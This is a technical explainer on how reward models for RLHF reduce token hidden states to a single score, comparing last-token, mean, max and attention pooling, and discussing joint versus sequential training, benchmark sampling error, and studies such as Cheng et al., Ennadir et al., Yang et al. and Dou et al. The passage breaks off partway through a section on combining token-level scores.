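# How reward models pool token representations into a score, and whether to train representation and pooling together

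## How a reward model turns a text into one number

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, called the score or reward. A higher score means a better response. Developers build reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. The network learns from many such comparisons and then scores responses that people would otherwise have to judge.

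Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to write more responses like those that scored well. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares the reward model to the environment that provides rewards in classical reinforcement learning, except that developers have to train the reward model on preferences. Developers also use the scores to pick the best of several candidate responses and to filter training data.

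Most reward models start out as language models, which compute a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A response of 500 tokens yields 500 vectors, and some rule has to reduce them to one score. The rule can use the last vector alone, an average of all of them, or an average with learned weights. Developers can train it at the same time as the network that computes the vectors, or afterwards, or without changing that network at all. Most papers change several of these choices at once, which makes it hard to tell from published results how much each one matters.

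### From tokens to a score

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gave a public reward model two versions of a response about Schrödinger's cat that differed in one word. One correctly said that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and the other wrongly said entanglement. Both accurately described a cat in a sealed box that is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct version scored 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

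To compute the score, the software first splits the prompt and response into tokens and joins them into one sequence. The sequence then passes through the layers of the backbone, the pretrained language model inside the reward model. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector. Backbones normally use causal attention, so each token's vector contains information only from that token and the ones before it. The vector a layer computes for a token is called the token's hidden state, and reward models mostly use the hidden states of the final layer.

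Because attention is causal, the prompt's hidden states are the same whatever response follows. The word "entanglement" can affect only its own hidden state and every later one. Only the last token's hidden state can depend on the whole text.

Pooling reduces the many hidden states to one vector, and the reward head, a small function that is often a single linear layer, maps that vector to the score. In the standard implementation that Lambert prints, pooling selects the hidden state of the last real token, skipping the filler tokens that software adds to shorter texts in a batch, and the head is one linear layer with one output. Reward models have used this last-token design since at least 2019. It is still the default in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. When vLLM converts an ordinary language model into a sequence-level reward model, it takes the last token's output,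 according to its documentation page *Reward Usages*.

Other designs use score aggregation: they apply the head to every token, sentence or reasoning step, then combine the resulting scores into one. vLLM has separate types for models that return one result per text, models that return one per token, and models that score reasoning steps. Whether a design combines representations or scores, "readout" means everything between the hidden states and the final score.

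### The Bradley-Terry loss

The training data consist of triples: a prompt x, a response y⁺ that an annotator preferred, and a response y⁻ that the annotator rejected. The usual way to learn from them goes back to a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item i a positive strength pᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score r, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores:

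P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If Δ is the preferred response's score minus the other's, the loss is −log σ(Δ), which some papers write in the equivalent form log(1 + e^(−Δ)). The loss is 0.69 when the two responses score the same, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. A pair that the model currently ranks in the wrong order therefore has more influence on training than a pair it ranks correctly. Treated as Bradley-Terry scores, the 4.48 and 4.47 of the two cat responses give the correct one a 50.25% probability of being preferred.

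The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so adding the same constant to both does not change the loss, as Lambert points out. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A score of 4.48 on one question and 2.1 on another therefore does not show that the first answer was better, since the loss does not require scores to be comparable across prompts. The bias term of a linear head, the number it adds to every score, also cancels out and receives no training signal. The scale of the scores does affect the loss, because doubling every difference changes the probabilities.

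The loss also does not indicate which part of a response is at fault. An annotator's verdict on the two cat responses is one bit of information about the whole text, so the model has to infer anything it learns about the word "entanglement" from many such verdicts. Most of the disagreement over pooling comes from this ambiguity, because the readout determines which tokens' vectors the verdict acts on directly.

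### Pooling by formula and by example

Write h₁ to h_T for the hidden states of a response with T tokens, and z for the pooled vector.

- Last-token pooling: z = h_T.
- Mean pooling: z = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T.
- Max pooling: each coordinate of z is the largest value which that coordinate takes in any of the T vectors.
- Attention pooling: z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_T h_T, with positive weights that add up to 1.

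Attention pooling computes the weights from the hidden states. A learned vector u gives each token a relevance value u·hₜ, and the softmax function turns these values into weights: aₜ = exp(u·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(u·hₛ), where the sum runs over all tokens s. This is much simpler than the attention inside the backbone because it produces a single set of weights for the entire text.

The formulas leave open whether to include the prompt's tokens. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) proposes a reward model that uses a mask of ones and zeros to average only the response tokens, but applies attention pooling to the prompt and response together. This choice matters most for the mean. If a prompt has 900 tokens and the response has 100, an average over all of them gives the response a tenth of the weight.

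In this example, a response has four tokens with hidden states (1, 0), (0, 2), (1, 0) and (2, 1). The second token is the wrong word, and the other three are harmless. The reward head is linear with weights (1, −1), so it subtracts the second coordinate from the first. Applied to each token separately, it gives 1, −2, 1 and 1.

| Pooling | Pooled vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | (2, 1) | 1 |
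| Mean | (1, 0.75) | 0.25 |
| Max | (2, 2) | 0 |
| Attention, weights 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | (0.4, 1.5) | −1.1 |

The same four vectors and the same head produce scores from 1 to −1.1, depending on the pooling method. Last-token pooling gives no weight to the vector of the wrong word. Mean pooling gives it a weight of 1/4, which would fall to 1/400 in a 400-token response. Attention pooling can give it most of the weight if training has found a vector u that assigns high relevance to errors of this kind. A badly chosen u, such as (5, 0), would put nearly all the weight on the harmless fourth token and produce a score near 1.

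The example overstates the case against last-token pooling, though, because it treats the four vectors as fixed. A real backbone computes the fourth hidden state from all four tokens, and a trained one may already have carried the error forward into that state. If the last vector were (0, 2) instead of (2, 1), last-token pooling would return −2, the lowest score of all. Mean pooling has its own weakness under causal attention, because the first token's vector counts as much as the others but cannot reflect an error that comes after it. The table shows how readouts differ on fixed vectors, but it takes experiments to find out whether they still differ once training has adapted the vectors to the readout.

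### When averaging vectors equals averaging scores

With a linear head it makes no difference whether one averages the vectors and then scores the result, or scores every token and then averages the scores. In the example the token scores 1, −2, 1 and 1 have the mean 0.25, which is also the score of the mean vector. The attention weights give 0.1 − 1.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = −1.1 by either route. In general, for a head with weights w and bias b,

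w·(a₁h₁ + … + a_T h_T) + b = a₁(w·h₁ + b) + … + a_T(w·h_T + b),

as long as the weights add up to 1. It does not matter that the attention weights themselves depend on the hidden states, because for any given text they are just numbers. So a paper that reports mean pooling with a linear head and a paper that reports averaged token scores with the same head may be describing one and the same function.

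The equality fails when the head is nonlinear. If the head replaces negative results with zero, as the common ReLU function does, the mean vector still scores 0.25, but the token scores become 1, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.75. The penalty for the wrong word disappears because the head sets that word's negative score to zero before the scores are averaged. With max pooling, the equality fails even when the head is linear. The pooled vector scores 0, while the highest token score is 1.

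Outcome reward models, which are used in practice, estimate the probability that a solution to a problem is correct. Lambert describes a version with a linear head that computes an unbounded value for each token and averages these values before applying the sigmoid σ to get a probability. Up to the sigmoid, this is the same as mean pooling. In the four-token example, averaging the values first gives σ(0.25) = 0.56, whereas averaging the four tokens' probabilities gives 0.58. The gap is small here, but it grows when a few tokens have extreme values, because the sigmoid flattens them. For example, a token at −20 adds almost the same amount to an average of probabilities as a token at −5.

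### Which parts the training changes

To score a text, a reward model needs hidden states that suit judging and a readout that uses them. The backbone was trained to predict the next token, a task that does not require its hidden states to separate sound responses from faulty ones. Changing the hidden states to suit judging is called representation adaptation. Developers do this by fine-tuning the backbone, which means continuing its training on the new task, or by adding layers after it.

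Developers can also freeze the backbone and train only the readout. This takes little compute because the hidden states never change, so developers can compute them once and store them. A linear head then has only a few thousand parameters to learn. But if no hidden state encodes the difference between "entanglement" and "superposition" in a form the readout can use, no pooling method will recover it.

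Sequential training adapts one part, freezes it and then trains the other. For example, a developer might fine-tune the backbone with a plain readout, then freeze the backbone and fit a more elaborate readout. Papers describe the backbone as frozen because it doesn't change in the second step, but what it learned beforehand matters. A backbone trained only on next-token prediction is a very different starting point from one also trained on half a million preference pairs.

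In joint training, the same loss updates the readout and the backbone, with its gradient passing through the readout into the backbone. The backbone can then adapt to the pooling rule. Under last-token pooling it can learn to carry evidence forward to the final position, and under mean pooling it can learn to spread evidence over many positions. This may well be an advantage, but it makes pooling rules harder to compare. If two jointly trained models are set up identically except for their pooling rule, their hidden states will also differ after training, and the gap between their scores will reflect both differences.

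The word "joint" can also cause confusion, because it can describe how a model was designed or how it was trained. Miao and colleagues present AdaJudge as a framework that jointly adapts representation and aggregation. They divide its computation into two stages, in which extra layers refine the hidden states and a pooling module then combines them. Both stages are trained together with a single loss, so AdaJudge is joint in both senses. However, the paper's experiments remove or replace components and never train the same components one after another. A gain over the simpler versions is therefore evidence for the design, but it doesn't show whether training the parts together works better than training them in turn.

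Updating every weight of a large backbone takes a lot of memory, so many reward models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that needs less memory and that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It leaves each pretrained weight matrix W₀ unchanged during training and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, with the rank r much smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original. After training, one can add BA to W₀, so the finished model runs no slower than the original.

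The saving depends on the rank. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 96, which Miao and colleagues use, A and B together have about 790,000, or just under 5% of that. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and adapted only two of the matrices in each attention layer. This shrank the file of trained weights from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. On the language tasks they tried, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or slightly better. They did not test whether this holds for reward models.

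LoRA changes a model's hidden states although it keeps the pretrained weights W₀ frozen, because the learned update BA alters what every adapted layer computes. A reward model trained with LoRA in its backbone therefore has an adapted representation and does not belong with the frozen-backbone designs.

### Measuring the result

Reward models are commonly evaluated by pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the better response receives the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. Adding a constant to all scores for a prompt doesn't change the accuracy, which suits reward models because the training loss leaves that constant undetermined. The size of the gap between two scores doesn't affect accuracy either, so the cat responses at 4.48 and 4.47 count as fully correct.

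Best-of-N is closer to actual use. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the software keeps the one with the highest score. For N = 2 this is a pairwise comparison. Larger N makes the task harder, because a single overrated bad response can spoil the choice. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well scores on their benchmark, a standard set of test items, predict success at best-of-N. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one right response among four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time on those. They then had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses per prompt, using prompts from seven other tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87.

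The link was much weaker for RLHF. Malik and colleagues trained a language model against 17 of the reward models with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring between roughly 50 and 68 on the benchmark gave about the same results as each other. Some top scorers did badly because they were derived from a different model than the one being trained. A pooling rule that adds three points of accuracy should therefore help with selecting responses, but it may not improve training.

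Research on pooling relies mostly on three older test sets. One is *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response: 358 for chat, 456 for harder chat, 740 for safety and 1,431 for reasoning. These four main sections count equally toward the overall score, so an average chat pair affects it about four times as much as an average reasoning pair. Older preference data also count, at half weight. The test is dated, since the best models had reached up to 97% on its reasoning data by late 2024. Leading models score about 20 points lower on its successor.

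RM-Bench, the source of the cat example, has 1,327 prompts (129 chat, 441 safety, 529 mathematics and 228 code). Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write most of both the good and bad responses, so that a reward model could not choose correctly just by recognising the stronger author. They produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Pairing each good version with each bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The "hard" score covers the comparisons in which the bad response has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model of the time, scored 46.6% on these, below the 50% expected from guessing.

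Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* to be difficult. They took hard questions with checkable answers, sampled several responses to each from GPT-4o, and kept the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. This produced 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. A second set of 270 pairs comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The five reward models they tested on the GPT-4o pairs scored between 59.4% and 64.3%, and four got exactly half of the coding pairs right.

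With so few pairs, chance can noticeably affect a model's score. If a model answers a share p of n independent pairs correctly, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). Miao and colleagues report 66.0% for AdaJudge on the 350 pairs, so the standard error is √(0.66 × 0.34 / 350), or about 2.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 61% to 71%. On the 42 coding pairs, the standard error at 50% is nearly 8 points, and a single pair changes the score by 2.4 points. RM-Bench scores vary less by chance. For a model near 70% in every domain, the standard error of the overall score is at most about 1.5 points, even if the nine comparisons for each prompt always succeed or fail together.

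Two models tested on the same pairs share part of this error, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap between their scores. If exactly one model is right on 70 of JudgeBench's 350 pairs, the standard error of the gap is about 2.4 points, so a lead of two points, or seven pairs, is smaller than one standard error. This standard error accounts only for the choice of test questions. Retraining the same design with a different random seed would also change the scores, and one training run per variant isn't enough to measure by how much.

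## Reading the score from the last token

The last-token design comes from OpenAI's early work on learning from human feedback. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) built a reward model from GPT-2 by applying a randomly initialized linear function to the network's final output vector. Annotators chose the best of four continuations of a text, and training raised the score of the chosen one relative to the other three. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used pairs of summaries and added a new linear head, also randomly initialized, to a model already fine-tuned to write summaries. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the same approach for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. It fine-tuned a language model on example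 answers, removed its output layer and trained the network to return one number.

A language model predicts the next token by applying a linear layer to the hidden state of the last token, with one output for every entry in its vocabulary. A reward model replaces that layer with one that computes a single output, the score, from the same hidden state. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) still describes a linear head on the final hidden state as the conventional design.

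### What the last position already computes

Only the last position can draw on the whole text, and the backbone already does some pooling of its own there. In every attention head of every layer, the last position T computes a weighted average

a₁Vh₁ + a₂Vh₂ + … + a_T Vh_T,

where h₁ to h_T are the hidden states from the layer below and V is a learned matrix. The weights come from a softmax over the products q·kₛ, up to a scaling constant. The network computes q, the query, from the last token's vector and kₛ, the key, from token s's vector.

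This is nearly the formula for attention pooling. The query q replaces the learned vector u but, unlike u, changes with the text. Attention pooling forms one such weighted average. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so its last position forms 1,024 of them before the reward head computes the score. Last-token pooling therefore uses a learned weighting of the tokens, and fine-tuning the backbone adapts that weighting to judging.

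Reading the score from the last token still differs from using a separate pooling layer in two ways. First, the score never uses the other tokens' final-layer states, because the last token's final hidden state draws on their states from the layer below. Second, the training signal enters the network at a single position and reaches earlier tokens only through the attention weights. If the last position puts almost no weight on a wrong word or on the later tokens that carry information about it, the loss has little influence on how the network represents that word. Mean pooling gives each token's vector a direct share of the signal, though only 1/T of it.

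The argument for using the last token also assumes that the attention layers are fine-tuned for judging, since pretraining optimizes the last position only to predict the next token.

### Which token counts as last

Software often appends an end-of-sequence token to mark where the text ends. Developers can compute the score from the hidden state of that token or of the last token before it, such as the final full stop. With causal attention, both hidden states can draw on the complete response, so access to the full text isn't a reason to prefer either one.

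The choice of pooling rule can affect accuracy in practice. In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B for one epoch on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (46,000 and 45,000 pairs), varying only the pooling rule. The last content token gave the highest test accuracy throughout training, and the end-of-sequence token was clearly worse. They suspect that the end-of-sequence token did not appear in LLaMA's pretraining data, and that fewer than 200,000 preference pairs were too few for the model to learn a good representation of it. If they are right, the score should be read from a position where the backbone has learned to compute something useful, as well as one that can attend to the whole text.

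That explanation should not apply to backbones trained on millions of texts or chat turns that end with a marker. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, used the closing marker's hidden state in a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B and reached 72.0% on validation pairs from the same Anthropic collection. Cheng and colleagues' standard model, which used the last content token, reached 73.0% on the helpful pairs and 72.5% on the harmless ones. The backbones and the amounts of training data differ, so this comparison can't show which position is better, but it gives no sign that using the marker seriously hurts the newer model.

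Code that reads the score from the last token can pick the wrong token. Many language models have no token reserved for padding, the filler added to shorter texts in a batch, so developers reuse the end-of-sequence token. A program that searches for the last token that isn't padding will then skip the real end-of-sequence token and return the one before it. The model still produces plausible scores, but it will do worse if training and deployment use different positions.

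Padding can go on either side of the text. Causal attention prevents real tokens from attending to padding on the right, but the software has to mask padding on the left. Truncation, which shortens texts that exceed the length limit, can also happen on either side. If the limit is 512 tokens, the prompt has 450 and the response has 100, cutting from the right removes the last 38 tokens of the response, including the position that the head was supposed to use. Cutting from the left removes the first 38 tokens of the prompt instead. If the prompt alone fills the limit, cutting from the right makes the preferred and rejected sequences identical, so the pair provides no training signal.

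Cheng and colleagues got their best results with padding on the right and truncation on the left. Moving the padding to the left made little difference on Anthropic's test pairs but clearly lowered accuracy on two datasets not used in this training run. Truncating on the right gave the worst results on Anthropic's pairs. The researchers think their preferred combination best matches how LLaMA was trained.

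In the serving software vLLM, the task for a reward model with one score per text is `classify`, and the task for token-level models is `token_classify`. For some models that score reasoning steps, users set the pooling type to `STEP` and specify the token that marks a step. The option `--convert classify` converts a model into a last-token scorer. By default, the conversion also applies a softmax, which suits classifiers with several classes. A softmax over a single output always equals 1, so anyone serving a reward model with one output has to check which function vLLM applies to the score.

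### Comparisons with other pooling rules

Cheng and colleagues also tried mean and max pooling in the same experiment. Using the last token worked better than either, and max pooling did worst. They published these results as learning curves without a table, for one backbone and one data collection.

The experiment's mean included all hidden states, even the prompt's, which are identical for both responses in a pair. With a prompt three times as long as each response, this shrinks the difference between the two scores to a quarter of what averaging over the response alone would give. Max pooling can also lose differences between the responses, because a prompt token may have the largest value in a coordinate for both, which makes the pooled value the same. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the last token over these two rules, but weaker evidence against averaging over the response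 alone.

Yang and colleagues compared readouts in a reward model that judges answers to questions about images and videos. They built the model on Molmo2-4B, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, and trained its language layers with LoRA at rank 64. They used 73,000 preference samples and six benchmarks, and varied only the readout.

| Vector taken from each response | Head | Average accuracy |
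|---|---|---|
| Last token | Two-layer | 64.8% |
| Mean of the response's tokens | Two-layer | 64.6% |
| First and last tokens, joined end to end | Two-layer | 63.4% |
| First plus last | Two-layer | 63.3% |
| First minus last | Two-layer | 62.7% |
| Last token | Linear | 64.0% |

The 0.2-point gap between last-token and mean pooling is too small to rank them. Two of the six benchmarks have only 240 and 495 questions, and sampling error on those two alone gives each method's average a standard error of about 0.65 points. The two methods also differ far more on individual benchmarks than they do on average.

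The result for the joined vectors is harder to explain as a loss of information. The head that received both the first and last tokens' vectors scored 1.4 points lower than the last-token model, even though it could have reproduced that model exactly by setting every weight on the first token's vector to zero. Differences of this size can therefore come from training or from chance.

The same caution applies to comparing the two-layer and linear heads. The two-layer head scores 0.8 points higher, with about 2.6 million parameters to the linear head's 2,600. Yang and colleagues tried five nonlinear functions in the two-layer head. SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, gave the 64.8%, while the other four gave between 60.5% and 64.0%, no better than the linear head. Part of SiLU's lead may be luck, because it was chosen on the same benchmarks used to measure that lead.

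In both experiments, the backbone trained together with each pooling rule and could adapt to it. The near-tie in Yang and colleagues' comparison is consistent with the backbone learning to put the relevant information in whichever tokens the pooling rule used. Later sections discuss Miao and colleagues' comparison of AdaJudge with fixed pooling rules on text, and work by researchers who freeze the backbone and report a different ranking.

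### Scoring several responses in one pass

Yang and colleagues' comparison comes from a model in which the last token can see more than usual. A standard reward model runs once for each response. Theirs joins the prompt and all N candidates into one sequence, with a special separator between the candidates:

prompt, response 1, separator, response 2, separator, …, response N.

The backbone processes this sequence once. The head then scores each response from the hidden state of its last token, just before the next separator. Because attention is causal, the last token of response 1 can attend only to the prompt and response 1, while the last token of response 4 can attend to all four responses, so its hidden state can encode a comparison with the other three.

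The training loss is −log(exp(r_best) / Σᵢ exp(rᵢ)), where r_best is the score of the response that annotators ranked first. For two responses, this equals the Bradley-Terry loss, and for four, it has the same form as the loss OpenAI used in 2019.

This model's score for a response also depends on the other responses and their order. Replacing the first of four responses, or reordering the same four, can change the fourth's score. Yang and colleagues shuffle the order during training so that the model doesn't learn to favour a position. Shuffling discourages position bias on average, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that a response gets the same score in every order.

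It also affects the pooling comparison. Even the first token of response 4 can attend to all of responses 1 to 3, though only to itself within response 4. The mean therefore averages vectors that can all include information from the earlier responses. It is unclear whether the last token and the mean would give results as close in a text-only model that scores responses separately.

Yang and colleagues compared joint and separate scoring on the same 73,000 samples. With Molmo2-4B as the backbone, average accuracy was 64.8% for joint scoring and 54.0% for separate scoring. With Qwen3-VL-4B, the averages were 65.1% and 63.0%, and separate scoring did better on three of the six benchmarks. The gain from joint scoring therefore clearly depends on the backbone. It also can't be attributed entirely to what the last token attends to, because the separate scorer used a pairwise loss while the joint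 scorer used a loss over all candidates, and about a third of the full training collection has more than two responses per sample.

The speedup is easier to attribute. With four candidates and a video in the prompt, one joint pass was up to 3.9 times as fast as four separate passes, because the model processed the video only once. For images, where the responses make up more of the sequence, it was about twice as fast.

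Yang and colleagues then used each reward model to train Molmo2-4B with group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. The method needs only the responses' relative scores, so it suits a reward model whose score for each response depends on the others. On WildVision, a test of open-ended answers about images, the win rate rose from 54.6% to 60.2% with joint scoring and to 55.8% with separate scoring.

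### When a fixed rule loses information

Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues (2025), in *Pool Me Wisely*, analysed pooling mathematically. They take two inputs that differ by at most ε and bound the probability that the pooled vectors differ by more than σ. The bound has the form

γ = K · c · ε / σ,

where K depends on the backbone's weights and c on the pooling rule. For n tokens with d-dimensional vectors, c is 1/√n for the mean, 1 for the last token, √min(n, d) for the maximum and √n for the sum.

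The proof first bounds how much the network can amplify a small change in the input. It multiplies this bound by c, the most that the pooling rule can amplify the result, then uses a standard inequality from probability theory to convert the distance into a probability. For the mean, c assumes the worst case, in which all n vectors shift in the same direction. If only one vector changes, the mean moves by 1/n of that change. With 400 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, c is 0.05 for the mean, 1 for the last token and 20 for the maximum.

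A reward model's score often has to change a lot in response to a small change in the text, such as "entanglement" in place of "superposition". The bounds suggest that the mean weakens the effect of such changes and that the last token can preserve it. But the bounds are upper limits, so a last-token model's score may still not change at all. A reward head can also compensate for a weakened signal with weights 20 times as large, unless those weights amplify irrelevant variation just as much. The theorem has no term for the ratio of useful to irrelevant variation. In joint training, K also changes with the pooling rule, because each rule produces a different backbone.

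For their experiments, Ennadir and colleagues froze the backbones and trained only what came after them. These are some of their results with Llama3-8B, in percent accuracy:

| Pooling | Banking questions, by type | Tweets, by class | Next token, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 45.1 | 60.4 | 90.6 |
| Mean | 87.6 | 67.3 | 56.0 |
| Max | 75.3 | 64.8 | 32.2 |
| Learned weight for each position | 88.9 | 67.5 | 87.4 |
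| Attention | 51.1 | 55.9 | 11.1 |

The last token is far ahead at predicting the next token, the task that shaped its hidden state, but far behind the mean at sorting banking questions, even though its hidden state is computed from the whole question. The learned position weights adapted to the task. With another backbone, Mistral-7B, they were nearly uniform for text classification and concentrated on the final token for next-token prediction. A more flexible readout helps only if training finds good weights for it. Attention pooling on Llama3-8B had a standard deviation of 34 points across runs on the banking questions, but it was among the best methods on the much smaller GPT-2.

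On these classification tasks, the last token and the mean rank in the opposite order from what Cheng and colleagues found with a fine-tuned backbone. The tasks and models also differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the most likely reason is that fine-tuning lets the last position collect the evidence the task requires. Ennadir and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study training the backbone and pooling end to end. Their rankings are a better guide to reward models with frozen backbones than to the usual fine-tuned ones, and even for frozen backbones the guidance is limited because the rankings come from tasks other than judging preferences.

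In *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (2025), Brothers divides a transformer's output vectors into signal, which the task needs, and noise, which it doesn't. Mean pooling, max pooling and a single summary token can each fail badly when the share of signal varies between inputs. Attention-based pooling can approximate the best possible summary whatever that share is, within error bounds that Brothers derives.

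A small calculation shows the problem for the mean. Suppose that k of T vectors contain the same signal of size s and the others contain independent noise with standard deviation ν. The mean then contains a signal of ks/T and noise of ν√(T − k)/T, so the ratio of signal to noise is

ks / (ν√(T − k)).

In a 400-token response, the ratio is about 14 s/ν when half of the tokens contain evidence and about 0.05 s/ν when only one does. Averaging should therefore work well for properties such as tone, which appear throughout a response, and badly for an isolated factual error.

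Brothers tested the theory on synthetic data, relational reasoning, multi-agent reinforcement learning and vision. The calculation applies most directly to a reward model with a frozen backbone, where training doesn't change which hidden states carry the signal. Fine-tuning can change k, because the backbone can learn to copy information about one wrong word into later hidden states.

### Reward models that neglect the prompt

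The last hidden state can depend on the prompt as well as the response, but training may do little to make the backbone use the prompt. With a linear head w, the score difference in a preference pair is w·(h⁺ − h⁻), where h⁺ and h⁻ are the last hidden states for the two responses, so anything the two states share cancels out. If the backbone computed one part of the state from the prompt alone and another from the response alone, the first part would have no effect on the loss. The prompt affects the loss only where the network combines it with the response, for example to check whether the answer addresses the question. A model that recognises fluent, polite responses can rank many pairs correctly without that check.

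Dou and colleagues tested how much a reward model depends on the prompt, which includes any earlier turns of the conversation. They trained the model on Anthropic's data and then removed more and more of the prompt, starting from the beginning. Accuracy on validation pairs was 72.0% with the full prompt, 71.9% without its first half, 68.5% without its first 90% and 61.8% without its first 97%. In one example, a good response's score rose from 2.87 to 2.95 when they edited the prompt so that the response no longer fitted it.

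Much of the text that Dou and colleagues masked first may have had no bearing on which response was better, so the masking result is weaker evidence of a problem than it first appears. The last tenth of a conversation usually contains the user's latest request, and they found that the relevant passages tend to come near the end. The result with 97% of the prompt masked is stronger evidence, because the model's accuracy was still well above chance.

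They also measured how the model distributes its attention, averaged over groups of layers. The prompt received between 5% and 22%, which they regard as too little. But the response received only 6% to 20%, and the prompt got at least as much in six of the seven groups. Most of the attention went to two markers, one at the start of the text and one between prompt and response. The second marker comes after the whole prompt, so its hidden state may contain a summary of the prompt. Low attention to the prompt's own tokens therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores the prompt.

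Their remedy, AttnRM, keeps the readout unchanged and adds two terms to the training objective. A separate language model first marks which segments of the prompt matter for judging the response. For each token i in those segments, the method computes the attention score q·kᵢ/√d at each layer, where q is the closing marker's query vector, kᵢ is the token's key vector, and d is the dimension of the key vectors. One term rewards a high average of these scores. The other penalises a large spread between tokens, because otherwise the model could raise the average by attending strongly to only a few of them.

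These are scores before the softmax, so the network could in principle satisfy the first term by raising every token's score by the same amount, which would leave the attention weights unchanged. Dou and colleagues report that attention to the prompt did increase.

AttnRM was more accurate than the standard model on all four sets of preference pairs from outside the training data, with gains of 1.6 to 2.4 points. It averaged 60.7%, compared with 58.8% for the standard model. WARM, a method that combines several reward models, averaged 60.1%, and AttnRM together with WARM averaged 60.9%.

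The differences were larger when the reward models were used to train language models with proximal policy optimization. On summarization, where a good answer depends heavily on the source text, the model trained with AttnRM won 62% of comparisons against the one trained with the standard reward model and lost 29%. On helpfulness prompts, it won 38% and lost 22%, with the rest tied.

Part of this gain depends on the language model that marks the relevant segments of the prompt, which gives AttnRM guidance that the standard reward model doesn't get. Excluding ties, AttnRM won 63.8% of comparisons on familiar kinds of prompt when GPT-4o marked the segments and 57.5% when the method treated the whole prompt as relevant. On unfamiliar prompts, the figures were 65.1% and 62.8%. The baselines also don't include a reward model with a different pooling rule, so the experiments don't show whether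 attention pooling over the prompt and response would bring a similar improvement without the extra labels.

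## Scoring every token and combining the scores

A reward model can also apply its head at many positions and combine the resulting scores. Reward models for robots and games did this before OpenAI's last-token models of 2019. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. A network computed a reward r for every time step, and the predicted choice depended on the sums:

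P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = σ(Σₜ r₁ₜ − Σₜ r₂ₜ).

People judged only whole clips, but training produced a reward for each step. Step-level rewards are also the main attraction of token scores for language models. A reinforcement learning algorithm can use them to identify which choices within a response were good, whereas a last-token score is available only once the response is complete.

### Why sums favour long responses

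The clips lasted one to two seconds, and both clips in a pair had the same number of steps. But two responses to a prompt rarely have the same length. If a model gives every token a score of 0.5, the scores sum to 10 for a 20-token response and 5 for a 10-token response. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the longer response a 99.3% chance of being preferred, even though its tokens score no higher. Averaging gives both responses a score of 0.5, so the chance is 50%.

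Summing token scores can let a reward model favor longer responses through the head's bias term b. The bias cancels out in a last-token model, but summing adds b(T⁺ − T⁻) to the score difference between the preferred and the rejected response, where T⁺ and T⁻ are their lengths. If annotators usually preferred the longer response, training will raise b. Annotators may have partly liked the length itself, but raising b lowers the loss without the model learning anything about content. Averaging the token scores removes b from the difference again, but with a linear head it equals mean pooling and dilutes isolated errors just as much.

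### Four ways to combine token scores

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, compared four aggregation functions. Their aim was to train a language model with feedback on every token when the preferences concern whole texts. The procedure is a loop:

1. The language model writes K responses to the same input, and an automatic metric ranks them. Human rankings would also work.
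2. The reward model gives each token a score between 0 and 1, and an aggregation function reduces these to one score e per response.
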